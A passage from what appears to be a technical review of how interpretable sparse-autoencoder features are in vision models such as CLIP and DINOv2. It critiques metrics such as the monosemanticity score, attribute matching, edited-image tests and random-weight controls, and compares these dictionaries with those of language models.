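For most neurons, rescaling probably puts the typical activation somewhere in the middle of the range, because neurons take both positive and negative values. An SAE feature, by contrast, is exactly zero on most images and stays at zero after rescaling.

The scores of CLIP's neurons fit this explanation. In all five places that Pach and colleagues tested in CLIP ViT-L/14, the neurons average 0.0135, with a standard deviation of at most 0.0004. Grandien and colleagues report an average similarity of about 0.01 between DINOv2 embeddings, though on a different set of images. With a CLIP model instead of DINOv2 as the second encoder, the same neurons score about 0.48, because CLIP gives all images more similar embeddings. The score therefore hardly distinguishes one neuron from another, and a score of 0.01 is poor evidence that a neuron responds to several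 unrelated things.

Part of the gap between neurons and features may therefore come from sparsity itself. Sparsity alone doesn't produce a high score, though, since a feature that fired on a few random images would also score 0.0135 on average. A high-scoring feature does pick out similar images, but the comparison can't show that the neurons lacked the same information. A fairer test would keep only each neuron's largest activations before scoring it, or compare the trained SAE with an equally sparse untrained one.

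### Scores for CLIP's features

When an SAE has as many features as the layer has neurons, its best feature scores between 0.57 and 0.86, depending on the layer and the type of SAE. The best neuron in each layer scores 0.01. With an expansion factor of 64, the best feature scores 1.00 in every layer. The table has more detail for Matryoshka SAEs on CLIP's final embedding, with DINOv2 as the second encoder.

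| Units | Number | Best | Mean | Worst | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 768 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | – |
| Features, expansion 1 | 768 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 66.8% |
| Features, expansion 4 | 3,072 | 0.89 | 0.23 | −0.03 | 74.1% |
| Features, expansion 16 | 12,288 | 0.91 | 0.19 | −0.07 | 77.6% |
| Features, expansion 64 | 49,152 | 1.00 | 0.13 | −0.12 | 78.2% |

At equal width, about 90% of the features score higher than the neurons. The neurons all score at the dataset average, so these features fire on images that are more alike than random ones. This is a much weaker result than each of them standing for one concept.

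Overall, scores rise up to an expansion factor of 4 and then fall, and they are lower at 64 than at 1. The number of high-scoring features keeps growing, but they make up a smaller share of the dictionary. A wide dictionary may still be the better choice for finding a feature for a particular concept, although a feature picked from it at random is more likely to score low.

The improvement also appears in encoders other than CLIP. The best feature in a Matryoshka SAE with an expansion factor of 4 scores 0.88 for SigLIP, 0.92 for WebSSL (trained without text) and 0.85 for AIMv2 (trained on images and text).

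### What the best feature hides

The best score is a poor guide to how a typical feature scores. At layer 11 with an expansion factor of 64, the best feature scores 1.00, but the mean is 0.03, barely higher than for the neurons. Across all the layers and widths tested, the mean is between 0.03 and 0.23. The best score also tends to rise with dictionary size simply because there are more features to choose from.

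In a wide dictionary, the highest and lowest scores can also depend on very few images. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, so with 49,152 features and a little over 20 active per image, the average feature fires on only about 20 images. If a feature fires on just two, its score is their similarity, so two near-identical photographs are enough for a score of 1.00. A feature that fires equally on $k$ images can't score below $-1/(k-1)$, because the more vectors there are, the less they can all point away from one another. A score of −0.12 is therefore possible only if the feature fires on about nine images or fewer, or if a few images have most of the weight.

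Sparsity also has a large effect on the mean score. For Matryoshka SAEs on the final embedding, the mean score falls from 0.37 with one active feature per image (K = 1) to 0.19 at K = 10, 0.16 at K = 20 and 0.07 at K = 50. But the SAE with the highest mean, K = 1, can only sort images into groups and describe each group with one feature, which is closer to clustering than to breaking an image down into its concepts.

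Jacquier and colleagues report means and medians instead of the best features' values, and find the same trend. In their plain TopK SAEs trained on ImageNet, the mean falls from 0.498 at K = 32 to 0.424 at K = 128 for CLIP, and by more than half for their label-trained transformer. These values aren't comparable with those of Pach and colleagues, because the two groups measure similarity with different encoders.

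Class labels give similar results. For CLIP, the share of a feature's activating images that belong to their most common class averages 22% at K = 32 and 10% at K = 128. Weighting the images by activation strength raises these shares to 29% and 17%, so a feature's strong activations are more consistent than its weak ones. When Jacquier and colleagues looked at the images for the label-trained model, the ten that most activated a feature tended to share a concept, while those in the middle and at the bottom of its activation range were less coherent.

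### Do people agree with the score?

Pach and colleagues tested the score against human judgement with 1,000 questions on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. For each question, participants saw two grids, each with the 16 images that most activate one unit, and chose the set that looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". The units came from the last layer of CLIP, two SAEs trained on it, and one trained on SigLIP. Seventy-one people took part, and the majority of three answers decided each question.

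The majority chose the unit with the higher score 82.8% of the time. Agreement was 56.6% when the scores differed by less than 0.1, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and rose to 100% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9. Scores computed with a CLIP model as the second encoder matched people's choices about as well as those computed with DINOv2, so the choice of encoder affects the values of the scores much more than their ranking.

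The 82.8% figure weights all score gaps between 0 and 0.9 equally, but large gaps are rare. In the dictionary with an expansion factor of 4, scores have a standard deviation of 0.19, so two features picked at random typically differ by about 0.2. At that gap, people agreed with the score roughly 70% of the time. The score is therefore useful for separating very coherent features from incoherent ones but unreliable for ranking two ordinary features.

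The question was also about similarity, which isn't quite the same as having one concept. A grid of yellow cars, lemons and raincoats has one concept, yellow, but people might well judge the images in a grid of koalas to be more similar. The participants saw only the top 16 images, so their answers can't validate the part of the score that depends on weaker activations.

### One concept, or one narrow concept?

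Grandien and colleagues treat the score as a measure of how specific a feature is. They tested this on the ImageNet classes, which belong to a tree of broader and narrower groups from WordNet, a database of English words. For example, "Pembroke corgi" is under "corgi", which is under "dog". They scored each group as if it were a perfect feature, with an activation of 1 on its members and 0 on all other images. In 94% of cases, the narrower group scored higher than the broader one directly above it.

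A perfect "dog" feature would normally score lower than a perfect "Pembroke corgi" feature, although each stands for one concept. A low score can mean that a feature mixes unrelated things, that its concept is broad, or that the second encoder doesn't give similar embeddings to images that share the concept. The last possibility may explain some of the low averages at layer 11, where features may respond to textures or shapes that DINOv2's embedding represents only weakly.

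Grandien and colleagues found a feature in CLIP that is hard to classify as monosemantic or polysemantic. It covers swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards, which they attribute to the captions CLIP learned from, where "pool" can mean any of them. One could call the feature monosemantic if the concept is the word "pool", or polysemantic if concepts are kinds of things.

### Do features follow a taxonomy?

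Even if broad features are legitimate, they may not cover sensible groups. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) compared features with the WordNet tree in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained one ReLU SAE with 12,288 features on the CLS token at each of the 40 layers of the largest DINOv2 model. For each feature, they listed the ImageNet classes that activate it and found the smallest WordNet group containing all of them. The feature's coverage is the share of that group's ImageNet classes that activate it. If the group has four classes and the feature fires on three, its coverage is 0.75. A second measure, height, shows how general the group is by averaging the number of steps up the tree from the classes to the group.

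Coverage is a strict measure. If a whale feature also fired on teapots, its group would have to be broad enough to include both, and its coverage would fall to almost zero.

At layer 24, most features fired either on a single class or on many dissimilar ones. At layer 36, 90 features fired on more than one class and had perfect coverage. These features fired on groups such as whales, warships, woodwind instruments, and sharks and rays. According to the paper's discussion, early layers match the taxonomy better, but in its results later layers do. The CLS token also has very few active features in early layers.

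*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025), by the same researchers, gives totals for all 40 layers. Coverage was above 0.99 for 479 of 491,520 features, compared with 6 of 491,520 random vectors and none of 61,440 neurons. The SAEs find groups that random directions don't, but the 479 features are only 0.1% of the total, and even the 90 at layer 36 are less than 1% of that layer's dictionary. The researchers also don't state whether the totals exclude features that fire on a single class, which automatically have perfect coverage.

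WordNet is only one reasonable way to group images. A feature for "yellow" or "Christmas" would fail this test even if it responded to nothing else, so the low percentages don't show that the other features are meaningless.

A Matryoshka SAE's early features have to be broad, but its groups of features didn't correspond to the levels of a taxonomy when Pach and colleagues tested one on iNaturalist, a collection of species photographs. They chose nested sizes of 3, 16, 69, 359 and 1,536 features to match the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families. For each feature, they measured how far down the tree of life its top 16 images share an ancestor. The average depth was 3.3 for the first group, 2.9 for the second and 4.1 for the last. Later features were more specific on the whole, but the second group was broader than the first.

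### Features with holes in them

A feature can also fail to fire where it should. Suppose one feature stands for "tennis" and another for "tennis racket". An image of a racket should activate both, but the SAE can use one fewer active feature by adding the general tennis direction to the racket feature's atom and leaving the tennis feature at zero. Researchers call this absorption. The tennis feature then stands for "tennis, except when there is a racket". MS can't detect this, because it compares only images on which the feature fires.

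Grandien and colleagues looked for absorption in six types of SAE trained on CLIP, DINOv2 and the multimodal model Gemma 4. They linked a broad feature to a narrower one if the broad one fired on at least 90% of the narrower one's activations, weighted by their strength. For a TopK SAE on CLIP, only about a third of the 6,144 features had any such link, and most of the hierarchies had two levels. The Matryoshka design of Zaigrajew and colleagues, which nests the number of active features, produced much deeper hierarchies, with over 1,100 features at the third level or below.

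Even among linked features, the broad one often weakened as the narrower one strengthened. Grandien and colleagues call this soft absorption and found it in every type of SAE that gave them a hierarchy to test. A feature's strength is therefore an unreliable measure of how much of its concept an image contains. An image with a very prominent racket could have a lower "tennis" activation than one with a racket in the background.

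Matching pursuit gave no links on CLIP, although *From Flat to Hierarchical* recommends it for recovering hierarchies. After the procedure subtracts one atom's contribution, what remains is seldom enough for a similar atom to fire too. Grandien and colleagues' method can find only hierarchies whose features fire together, so it would miss one in which the narrower feature replaces the broader one or adds only the detail that the broader one lacks.

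They suggest that an SAE with consistent activations could be more useful than a sparser one with inconsistent ones. This suggestion conflicts with choosing K by the monosemanticity score, which favours the sparsest codes.

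## Do the measures of interpretability agree, and do they detect an untrained dictionary?

The monosemanticity score compares a feature's images with one another, but not with a label or description that a person could check. Other measures use labels or words. As a control, one can compute any of these measures on an untrained dictionary and see whether the score drops.

### Matching features to labelled attributes

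In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) start from concepts that people have already labelled. They use CUB, a set of bird photographs with 312 attributes such as "striped breast", and COCO, a set of everyday scenes with labels for 80 kinds of object. They treat each feature as on or off for each image and measure how closely it coincides with each attribute.

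Their basic measure is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of images the feature fires on that have the attribute) and recall (the share of images with the attribute that the feature fires on). Suppose only images 1 to 4 have the attribute. Feature A fires on images 1 and 2, so its precision is 1, its recall is 0.5, and its F1 is 0.67. Feature B fires on images 3, 4 and 5 and has an F1 of 0.57. Neither feature matches the attribute well alone, but if we count the attribute as present whenever A or B fires, the pair covers images 1 to 5, with a precision of 0.8, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.89.

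This matters because SAEs often split a concept over several features. To find such sets, Klotz and colleagues adapt matching pursuit to on/off data:

1. Pick the feature that best fits the attribute.
2. Remove the images on which it fires from the target.
3. Pick the feature that best fits what is left.
4. Stop when the F1 of the whole set no longer improves, or when the set has three features.

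Feature selection gives precision more weight than recall because a later feature can add images that an earlier one missed, but it can't remove images that the earlier one wrongly included.

The removal step makes a large difference. For a Matryoshka SAE with 2,048 features on COCO, the ten individually best features scored 0.16 as a set, while a set built step by step scored 0.40. Both figures are after subtracting the score of an untrained SAE of the same size, because larger dictionaries produce more matches by chance, even without training. With up to 20 features allowed per attribute, half of the CUB attributes needed five or fewer.

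Some features did not fit the concept they were matched to. One feature matched to "sports ball" fired most on four tennis pictures, one of which had no visible ball. Features matched to "orange upperparts" fired on birds with orange underparts, so they seem to represent the colour regardless of where it is on the body. None of the top images for "purple underparts", which is rare in CUB, had the attribute. In other cases the feature was right and the label was wrong, which makes the score too low.

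### Changing one thing in the picture

The tennis example shows a weakness of matching, since a feature can coincide with an attribute without representing it. Klotz and colleagues therefore built pairs of images that differ in one labelled respect. For synCUB, they gave the image generator Flux2 a photograph of a bird and a reference picture, and had it change one attribute, such as a solid breast to a spotted one. For synCOCO, they had it remove every object of one kind from a scene. They kept 2,933 synCUB pairs and 2,534 of the 9,000 synCOCO pairs they generated.

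The perturbation score (they call it TAPAScore) is

$$\Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}},$$

where $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average change in the features matched to the attribute that the edit adds, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ the average change in those matched to the attribute it removes. A matched set counts as on if any of its features fires. If the "spotted" set switches on and the "solid" set switches off, that pair contributes 1 − (−1) = 2. In synCOCO nothing is added, so the most a pair can contribute is 1.

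The edits aren't perfect. People checked every synCOCO pair but only the synCUB pairs that an automatic classifier flagged. In a blind recheck, they rejected about 11% of a sample of the unflagged synCUB pairs.

Feature sets matched to attributes that the edit didn't change also switched on or off, in 21% of cases in synCUB and 12% in synCOCO. Klotz and colleagues call these rates low. The switches probably don't inflate the perturbation score much, since those in opposite directions cancel out in the average. But 21% is high for anyone who wants to use the features to identify attributes in a single image.

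### What happens with an untrained SAE

For CLIP, Klotz and colleagues computed several measures on trained SAEs, a TopK SAE with random weights, and random activations. Attribute matching was clearly lower for the untrained SAE and the random activations than for the trained SAEs, and the perturbation score was nearly zero.

The monosemanticity score hardly changed on either dataset. A related score, based on a predictor trained to connect features to labels, failed to separate the conditions on CUB but did better on COCO. A third measure, of how well the sparse code preserves which images are neighbours in the original embedding, was higher for the untrained SAE. This isn't very surprising, because random projections tend to preserve distances even if no feature means anything.

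Pach and colleagues designed the monosemanticity score for single features, but Klotz and colleagues averaged it over whole dictionaries, as they acknowledge. Pach and colleagues also wanted a large and varied set of images, whereas every picture in CUB shows a bird, so any group of them will look fairly similar. Even an untrained feature fires on images whose embeddings lie in some arbitrary direction, and CLIP places similar images in similar directions, so those images will tend to be alike. A high score is therefore still good evidence that a single feature's images are alike, but a dictionary's average score doesn't reliably show that training achieved anything.

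### Larger dictionaries and real changes

Klotz and colleagues trained dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 features on CLS tokens, with K = 32 for every type except JumpReLU. The table shows the CLIP results by dictionary size.

| SAE | Attribute match, CUB | Response to edits, synCUB | Response to edits, synCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | Best at 512 features | Follows the match | Falls beyond about 1,000 |
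| Matryoshka | Best at 256 | Follows the match | Best at 2,048, but lower than the others overall |
| TopK | Best at 2,048 | Peaks early, then falls sharply | Falls beyond about 1,000 |
| JumpReLU | Best at 4,096 | Roughly level | Falls only at 4,096 |

On COCO, the attribute match improved with dictionary size for every type before levelling off, so in three of the four types the largest dictionaries matched the labels well but responded less to real changes. Across all the trained dictionaries, the two measures were positively correlated on synCUB, but on synCOCO the correlation was close to zero for sets of features and negative for single features. A good attribute match therefore can't replace a test with edited images.

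Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes, but I would not apply that advice to the large dictionaries described earlier. CUB has only about 6,000 training images. On held-out CUB images, the reconstruction error of the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs rose as the dictionary grew, which suggests overfitting. The best sizes for these two types on CUB are also smaller than the 1,024 dimensions of CLIP ViT-L/14, so those dictionaries aren't overcomplete. With DINOv2 the decline was milder, and the Matryoshka SAE responded best to the synCUB edits at the largest sizes. A dictionary trained on a million varied images might behave differently.

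### The linear-probe ceiling

To estimate how good the match could be, Klotz and colleagues trained a linear probe for each attribute (a logistic regression that predicts the label from the raw embedding) and scored it the same way as the features. On CUB with CLIP, every type of SAE scored well below the probe at every size, so the embedding contains information about these attributes that no small set of features isolates.

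The probe, however, is trained with labels and can weigh all the dimensions of the embedding at once. The SAE is trained without labels, and the matching procedure uses at most three of its features and ignores how strongly they activate. Some of the missing information may therefore still be in the sparse code, spread over more features or carried by their activation strengths. A probe trained on the whole code would show how much of it remains.

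Klotz and colleagues tried one method that uses the strengths, a standard version of matching pursuit, and it didn't help. On CUB it scored about the same as the untrained baseline. On COCO it was competitive for small and medium dictionaries, but its matches responded less to edits.

### Predicting activations from a description

Labels cover only the concepts that someone thought to annotate. The autointerpretability score (AIS) comes from the describe-and-predict method mentioned earlier, which needs no labels. Chiaburu and colleagues carried it over from text to images by turning patches into captions:

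1. Cut each image into a 4 × 4 grid, and have LLaVA describe the textures, shapes and colours in each of the 16 cells.
2. Take the ten images that most activate a feature. Give a language model the captions for five of them, with the feature's activation in each cell on a scale from 0 to 10, and ask what the active cells have in common.
3. Give the language model this description, along with the captions for the other five images and five random ones, and ask it to predict the activation in all 160 cells.
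4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the true activations.

The language models were small, open versions of Google's Gemma. On one SAE, Gemma 4 with 12 billion parameters reached an average AIS of 0.35. Shuffling the captions among the cells lowered the average to −0.01, so the score depends on what the captions describe. The version with 4 billion parameters did nearly as well (0.33), and the one with 26 billion did no better.

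A description can score well even if it misses some of what activates a feature. In one published example, Gemma described a feature as responding to green vegetation, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.76 with the true values. But the cells used to write the description included a blue sky with clouds, where the feature had an activation of 6, the same as on a leaf and higher than on a field of grass. Half of the test images activate the feature strongly and half are random, so a description can get a high correlation just by telling the two groups apart. Test images with vegetation that doesn't activate the feature would be a harder and more useful test.

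### The check against people

Chiaburu and colleagues also asked people to do the same task. Participants looked at images with the activations drawn on top, described what each feature responds to, and predicted its activations on new images as low, medium or high. After excluding people whose descriptions were vague or missing, the researchers had answers from 16 people for two features, one for branches and one for water.

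Across 14 images, the language model's AIS correlated with people's at r = 0.62, but the 95% interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87, so the true correlation could be anywhere from weak to strong. Gemma's predictions were better than the average person's for both features, at 0.66 against 0.51 for branches and 0.88 against 0.63 for water.

The more serious problem is that the 14 points are images from only two features, both easy to name. The result suggests that people and Gemma find the same *images* hard to predict. Showing that AIS picks out the *features* that people find interpretable would require many features, including some that make no sense. The 1,000 comparisons that Pach and colleagues collected for the monosemanticity score are much stronger evidence, although they concern similarity rather than descriptions.

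### Why two scores for the same thing disagree

Chiaburu and colleagues trained 27 SAEs, one for each combination of three SAE types, three encoders (DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer trained on labels) and three datasets. Their main finding is that AIS and the monosemanticity score don't correlate as they should if both measured interpretability, and that neither correlates strongly with reconstruction, sparsity or dictionary structure. Calculated from their published averages, the correlation between the two scores is about −0.3.

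The table shows their results averaged over the nine combinations of encoder and dataset. Every dictionary has 12,288 features, and the activations have 384 or 768 dimensions.

| SAE | Features active per patch | R² | Monosemanticity score | AIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | about 6,150 | 96% | 0.040 | 0.26 |
| TopK | about 2,400 | 94% | 0.022 | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit | 100 | 95% | 0.006 | 0.35 |

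The ReLU and TopK dictionaries are hardly sparse. On a typical patch, half of each ReLU SAE's features are active, which is at least eight times the number of dimensions in the activation. Batch normalisation in the encoder is a likely cause, since it centres each feature's output near zero. The L1 penalty was also very small. Pach and colleagues used 20 active features per image. If features are interpretable because they are sparse, we can learn little from most of these dictionaries about SAEs as people normally use them. The matching pursuit SAEs are the exception, and they have the highest AIS in six of the nine combinations.

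A separate problem is that papers normalize the monosemanticity score differently. The published version of Pach and colleagues' paper divides the weighted sum of similarities by the sum of the weights. Chiaburu and colleagues divide it by the number of image pairs, as does the formula in Pach and colleagues' preprint. Dividing by the number of pairs gives a feature a score of only about $p^2 s$ if it fires at full strength on a share $p$ of the images and those images have an average similarity of $s$. A feature that fires at full strength on every koala image and no others would score 0.00009 if koalas appeared in 1% of the images and those images had an average similarity of 0.9. A unit that fires at half strength on every image would score a quarter of the dataset's average similarity, or 0.0025 if that average were 0.01.

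This version therefore gives higher scores to features that fire often. In all nine combinations, the densest SAE scores highest and the sparsest scores lowest. Pach and colleagues can't have used this formula for their results, because a feature could then reach their top score of 1.00 only if it fired at full strength on every image and all the images had identical embeddings.

The same problem explains why Chiaburu and colleagues found slightly higher monosemanticity scores for DINOv2's own neurons than for SAE features at all four layers they tested, the opposite of what Pach and colleagues found. Neurons are active on most images, so dividing by the number of pairs favours them. SAE features scored higher on AIS, with 0.35 against 0.28 for neurons at the final layer. The AIS comparison is less reliable at earlier layers, where up to 181 of the 200 neurons gave no usable score.

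So these results don't show that a properly computed monosemanticity score disagrees with AIS. A fair test would compare the two scores feature by feature within one sparse dictionary, instead of their averages over different encoders and datasets.

### Were the ReLU dictionaries trained at all?

Chiaburu and colleagues include the largest cosine similarity between any two atoms among their structural measures. For the ReLU SAEs, it is 0.3146 for DINOv2 and 0.2111 for both other encoders on all three datasets. These values shouldn't match to four decimal places across dictionaries trained on different images. For 12,288 random directions, the expected value is roughly 0.29 in 384 dimensions and 0.20 in 768.

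Most likely, the atoms barely moved from their random starting values, and the SAEs reconstructed well because the encoder learned to combine thousands of random directions. (The researchers may instead have computed this one measure before training.) Atoms that stayed near their starting values would explain why the denser codes come with *less* similar atoms, a pattern that Chiaburu and colleagues present as evidence against the linear representation hypothesis.

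If this is right, dictionaries with almost random atoms had three times the average AIS of the TopK dictionaries. This is possible because AIS depends only on when a feature fires, which the encoder determines, and not on the feature's atom.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this kind of dictionary, mainly for language models, by training SAEs with one part held at or near its random starting values. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma 2, with an average of 160 active features. "Finding a concept" is the accuracy of a classifier that uses a single feature, where guessing scores 0.5. "Editing" measures whether changing features alters one fact in the model's answers without altering others.

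| What the SAE could learn | Variance explained | Finding a concept | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Atoms only near their random start | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Encoder only, atoms random | 57% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Atoms and thresholds, encoder random | 48% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Automatic descriptions were also almost as accurate for an SAE whose atoms were kept near their random initial values as for a fully trained one (0.88 against 0.90). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual measures can't show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

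The conclusion holds for any measure used alone, but the controls are less random than they sound. An atom counts as "near" its starting direction if the cosine similarity between them is at least 0.8. Such an atom can still have a component of length 0.6 in a learned direction, whereas two random directions in this model typically overlap by about 0.02. The dictionaries with a fully random part did clearly worse at reconstruction and editing. No single control matched the trained SAE on every measure, and with a random encoder only about 30% of the features had descriptions that were more than 70% accurate.

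They also tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features, each a direction in 100 dimensions, and about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance. But TopK recovered only 43% of the true features, and BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. An SAE can therefore reconstruct its input well while missing most of the true features, especially the rare ones.

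This paper has much less evidence for images. Korznikov and colleagues compared Prisma's SAEs for layers 3, 5, 7 and 9 of CLIP ViT-B/32 with SAEs that had entirely random weights. For features that fire on fewer than 0.1% of inputs, they showed images from different points in each feature's activation range. Some trained features at layers 3 and 9 had clearer concepts, but many at layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous, and they write that the distinction "is not always sharp". They report no scores or human ratings, so the comparison gives a reason to run the random-weight control on vision dictionaries but doesn't measure how trained and random ones differ.

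### Which measure answers which question

| Question | Measure | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Do the images that activate this feature look alike? | Monosemanticity score, divided by the summed weights | Its average barely changes for an untrained SAE |
| Can a description predict where the feature fires? | AIS | Depends on the captions, and ignores the atom |
| Does the dictionary have features for these known attributes? | Attribute matching, minus an untrained SAE's score | Needs labels; a match may be a coincidence |
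| Do those features respond when the attribute changes? | Perturbation score | Needs edited pairs, and a good match first |
| How much does the encoder represent that single features miss? | Gap to a linear probe | The probe learns from labels |

Attribute matching and the perturbation score, used together, are the best-supported way to choose a dictionary for a known set of concepts. Neither works for a feature whose concept nobody has labelled, so the monosemanticity score and AIS are still useful in open-ended exploration for deciding which features to look at first.

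Klotz and colleagues compared their scores only with wholly random weights and random activations, which are easy controls to beat. An SAE with a trained encoder and random atoms would be a harder test, and it might well pass attribute matching, which also depends only on when features fire. Steering depends on the atoms, so it could detect an untrained dictionary that the other measures miss.

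## Are vision dictionaries as interpretable as those of language models?

Existing comparisons don't show that either kind of dictionary is more interpretable. Vision dictionaries often have far more features active at once than language dictionaries, but the number depends heavily on how researchers train them. Both kinds have description scores, but from experiments that differ in almost every respect.

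### How many features are active at once

Joseph and colleagues found 300 to 700 active features on a typical patch token of CLIP ViT-B/32, compared with 20 to 50 on a token of GPT-2 small, an early language model. Patches near the centre of the image had the most active features, even in the last layer. Both models have 768-dimensional activations, which makes the counts easier to compare. But the training recipes differ, because they trained the CLIP dictionaries themselves and used publicly released GPT-2 dictionaries trained by others.

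When hundreds of features are active, a high R² is weak evidence that the encoder builds its activations from those particular features. If 768 active atoms point in independent directions, some weighted sum of them equals any 768-dimensional activation exactly, whatever the atoms stand for. Even 500 atoms picked at random would capture about 65% (500/768) of the squared length of a random vector, while 20 would capture less than 3%. These calculations allow negative weights, which an SAE doesn't, but an SAE can also choose its atoms to suit each activation.

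The number of active features also depends on the L1 penalty. For the output of the small network in CLIP's first layer, Joseph and colleagues got 598 active features and 98.7% of the variance explained with a penalty weight of 0.00001. With ten times the penalty, they got 57 active features and 89.2%. The second result is close to GPT-2's range. But three layers later, the stronger penalty still left 417 active features and explained only 78% of the variance, so the choice of penalty doesn't fully explain the gap with GPT-2.

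*Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) reports that its ReLU dictionaries trained on all tokens have an average L0 above 768 at 11 of the 12 layers in the residual stream, reaching 2,068 at one of them. Other dictionaries in the release suggest that CLIP doesn't need this many active features. The table compares two types of SAE trained only on CLS tokens, with layers numbered from 0 to 11.

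| Layer | ReLU: active features | ReLU: variance explained | TopK: active features | TopK: variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 507 | 94% | 64 | 93% |
| 7 | 493 | 88% | 64 | 90% |
| 9 | 522 | 74% | 64 | 85% |
| 11 | 386 | 65% | 64 | 84% |

At layer 11, TopK explains much more of the variance with a sixth as many features. The ReLU SAEs had almost no sparsity penalty and may also have been undertrained. One pass over ImageNet's CLS tokens in batches of 4,096 takes about 313 steps, and the learning rate warmed up for the first 200.

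Joseph and colleagues' finding that few features are active on the CLS token in early layers also depends on the dictionary. At layer 0, the SAE trained on all tokens has about 40 active features on the CLS token, while the ReLU SAE trained only on CLS tokens has 935, out of only about 2,100 that ever fire. The CLS token has received little information from the patches at that point, so it is probably almost the same for every image, and most of those 935 features can't be distinguishing between images.

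### Why might images need more features?

Joseph and colleagues suggest four reasons for the gap with GPT-2. Images may contain more information per token than text. Patches are large, so each may cover several things. Patch tokens and the CLS token do different jobs and may need different levels of sparsity. Finally, the training methods come from work on language models, and methods designed for images might produce sparser codes.

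They illustrate the second reason by comparing whole inputs. CLIP ViT-B/32 has about 50 tokens per image, so 500 active features per token make about 25,000 in total. GPT-2 accepts up to 1,024 tokens, so 25 active features per token make about the same total. But 1,024 is only GPT-2's maximum input length, and there's no particular reason why a photograph should contain as much as a text that long.

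A better test would change only the patch size. Lim and colleagues' dictionaries for CLIP ViT-B/16, which has four times as many patches as ViT-B/32, average 149 to 299 active features. This is fewer than for ViT-B/32, as the explanation predicts, but the training settings also differ.

They also cite an extreme case, Daujotas's SAE for CLIP image embeddings, in which they measured 122,631 active features per image out of 163,840. This is hard to reconcile with Daujotas's own report that only 35% of the features, or about 57,000, ever fired. One possible cause is that the two measurements scaled the SAE's input differently.

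Other dictionaries narrow the gap in the number of active features. Fel and colleagues' dictionary for DINOv2 has only eight active features per token, with an R² above 88%. For Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger language model than GPT-2, Templeton and colleagues report at most just under 300 active features per token, with at least 65% of the variance explained. The range of 20 to 50 therefore describes one set of GPT-2 dictionaries, and dictionaries for other language models can have many more active features. A fair comparison would plot R² against L0 for both kinds of model, using the same type of SAE and the same amount of training.

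### Description scores for images, text and proteins

Chiaburu and colleagues compare their autointerpretability score (AIS) for images with published scores for a text model and a protein model. They conclude that the image features compare favourably with the text features but score below the protein features.

| | Images | Text | Proteins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average AIS | 0.35 | about 0.15 | about 0.66 |
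| Model explained | DINOv2, on bird photographs | Pythia-70M, a small language model | ESM2, a protein model |
| Language model used for scoring | Gemma 4, 12 billion parameters | GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | Claude 3.5 |
| Features scored | 100 | 150 | 200 |

The scores don't support a ranking. All three come from the final layer. That is a poor choice for text, because Cunningham and colleagues, who produced the text score, found that their features' advantage over neurons shrank towards the last layers. The text score also dates from 2023, and language models have since become much better at this kind of task. For images, the language model works only from captions, which can leave out the texture or shape that activates a feature.

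The task may also be easier for images. In text, a feature may fire on one word and not on the next, so the prediction has to be right word by word. The image scores use activations averaged within each cell of a 4 × 4 grid. A feature for water may be active in most cells of a lake photograph, so recognising that the photograph shows a lake can be enough to predict much of the feature's activity.

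The scores also vary widely within the image experiments. Across Chiaburu and colleagues' 27 combinations of SAE, encoder and dataset, the average AIS ranges from 0.02 to 0.43. Using the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 instead of the 12-billion-parameter one lowers the 0.35 in the table to 0.20, and moving from the final layer to layer 5 raises it to 0.40. With the same photographs and encoder, these two changes produce a range about as wide as the difference between images and text.

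A high automated interpretability score for text wouldn't by itself show that language model dictionaries are more interpretable than vision dictionaries. Such scores can fail to distinguish a trained language model from one with random weights, as the title of *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) states. A comparison between images and text would need random-weight controls for both the vision and language models.

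### Training on images and captions together

CLIP offers the closest thing to a matched comparison because it has both an image encoder and a text encoder. Yan and colleagues trained one TopK SAE on the outputs of both. For each feature, they took the 20 images and the 20 captions that activated it most and measured how similar the items in each set were. The SAE's features were more coherent than CLIP's own neurons for both images and captions.

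Yan and colleagues' score isn't suited to ranking images against captions, though. Half of the score is the percentage by which a feature's top items are more similar to each other than random items are. Suppose random images have a similarity of 0.5 and a feature's top images 0.75, while random captions have 0.1 and its top captions 0.2. The increase is 50% for the images and 100% for the captions, even though similarity rose by 0.25 for the images and only 0.1 for the captions. The other half avoids this problem by counting how often pairs of top items are more similar than random pairs, but the score averages the two halves.

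Lee and colleagues also used a matched design, training separate SAEs on CLIP's image and caption embeddings, but they compared the directions of the features. In both cases the text is short captions, and CLIP's text encoder learned to match captions to pictures rather than to continue text, so the results may not carry over to a language model such as GPT-2.

*The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) tests how well individual SAE features detect labelled concepts in both image and text datasets. For text, relying on a feature's strongest activations worked best. For images, it did about as well as averaging over all tokens. This fits the idea that a concept in text is often concentrated in a few words, while one in an image can spread over many patches. However, the test compares ways of using activations and doesn't measure whether image or text features are more interpretable.

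### What is easier to check in each

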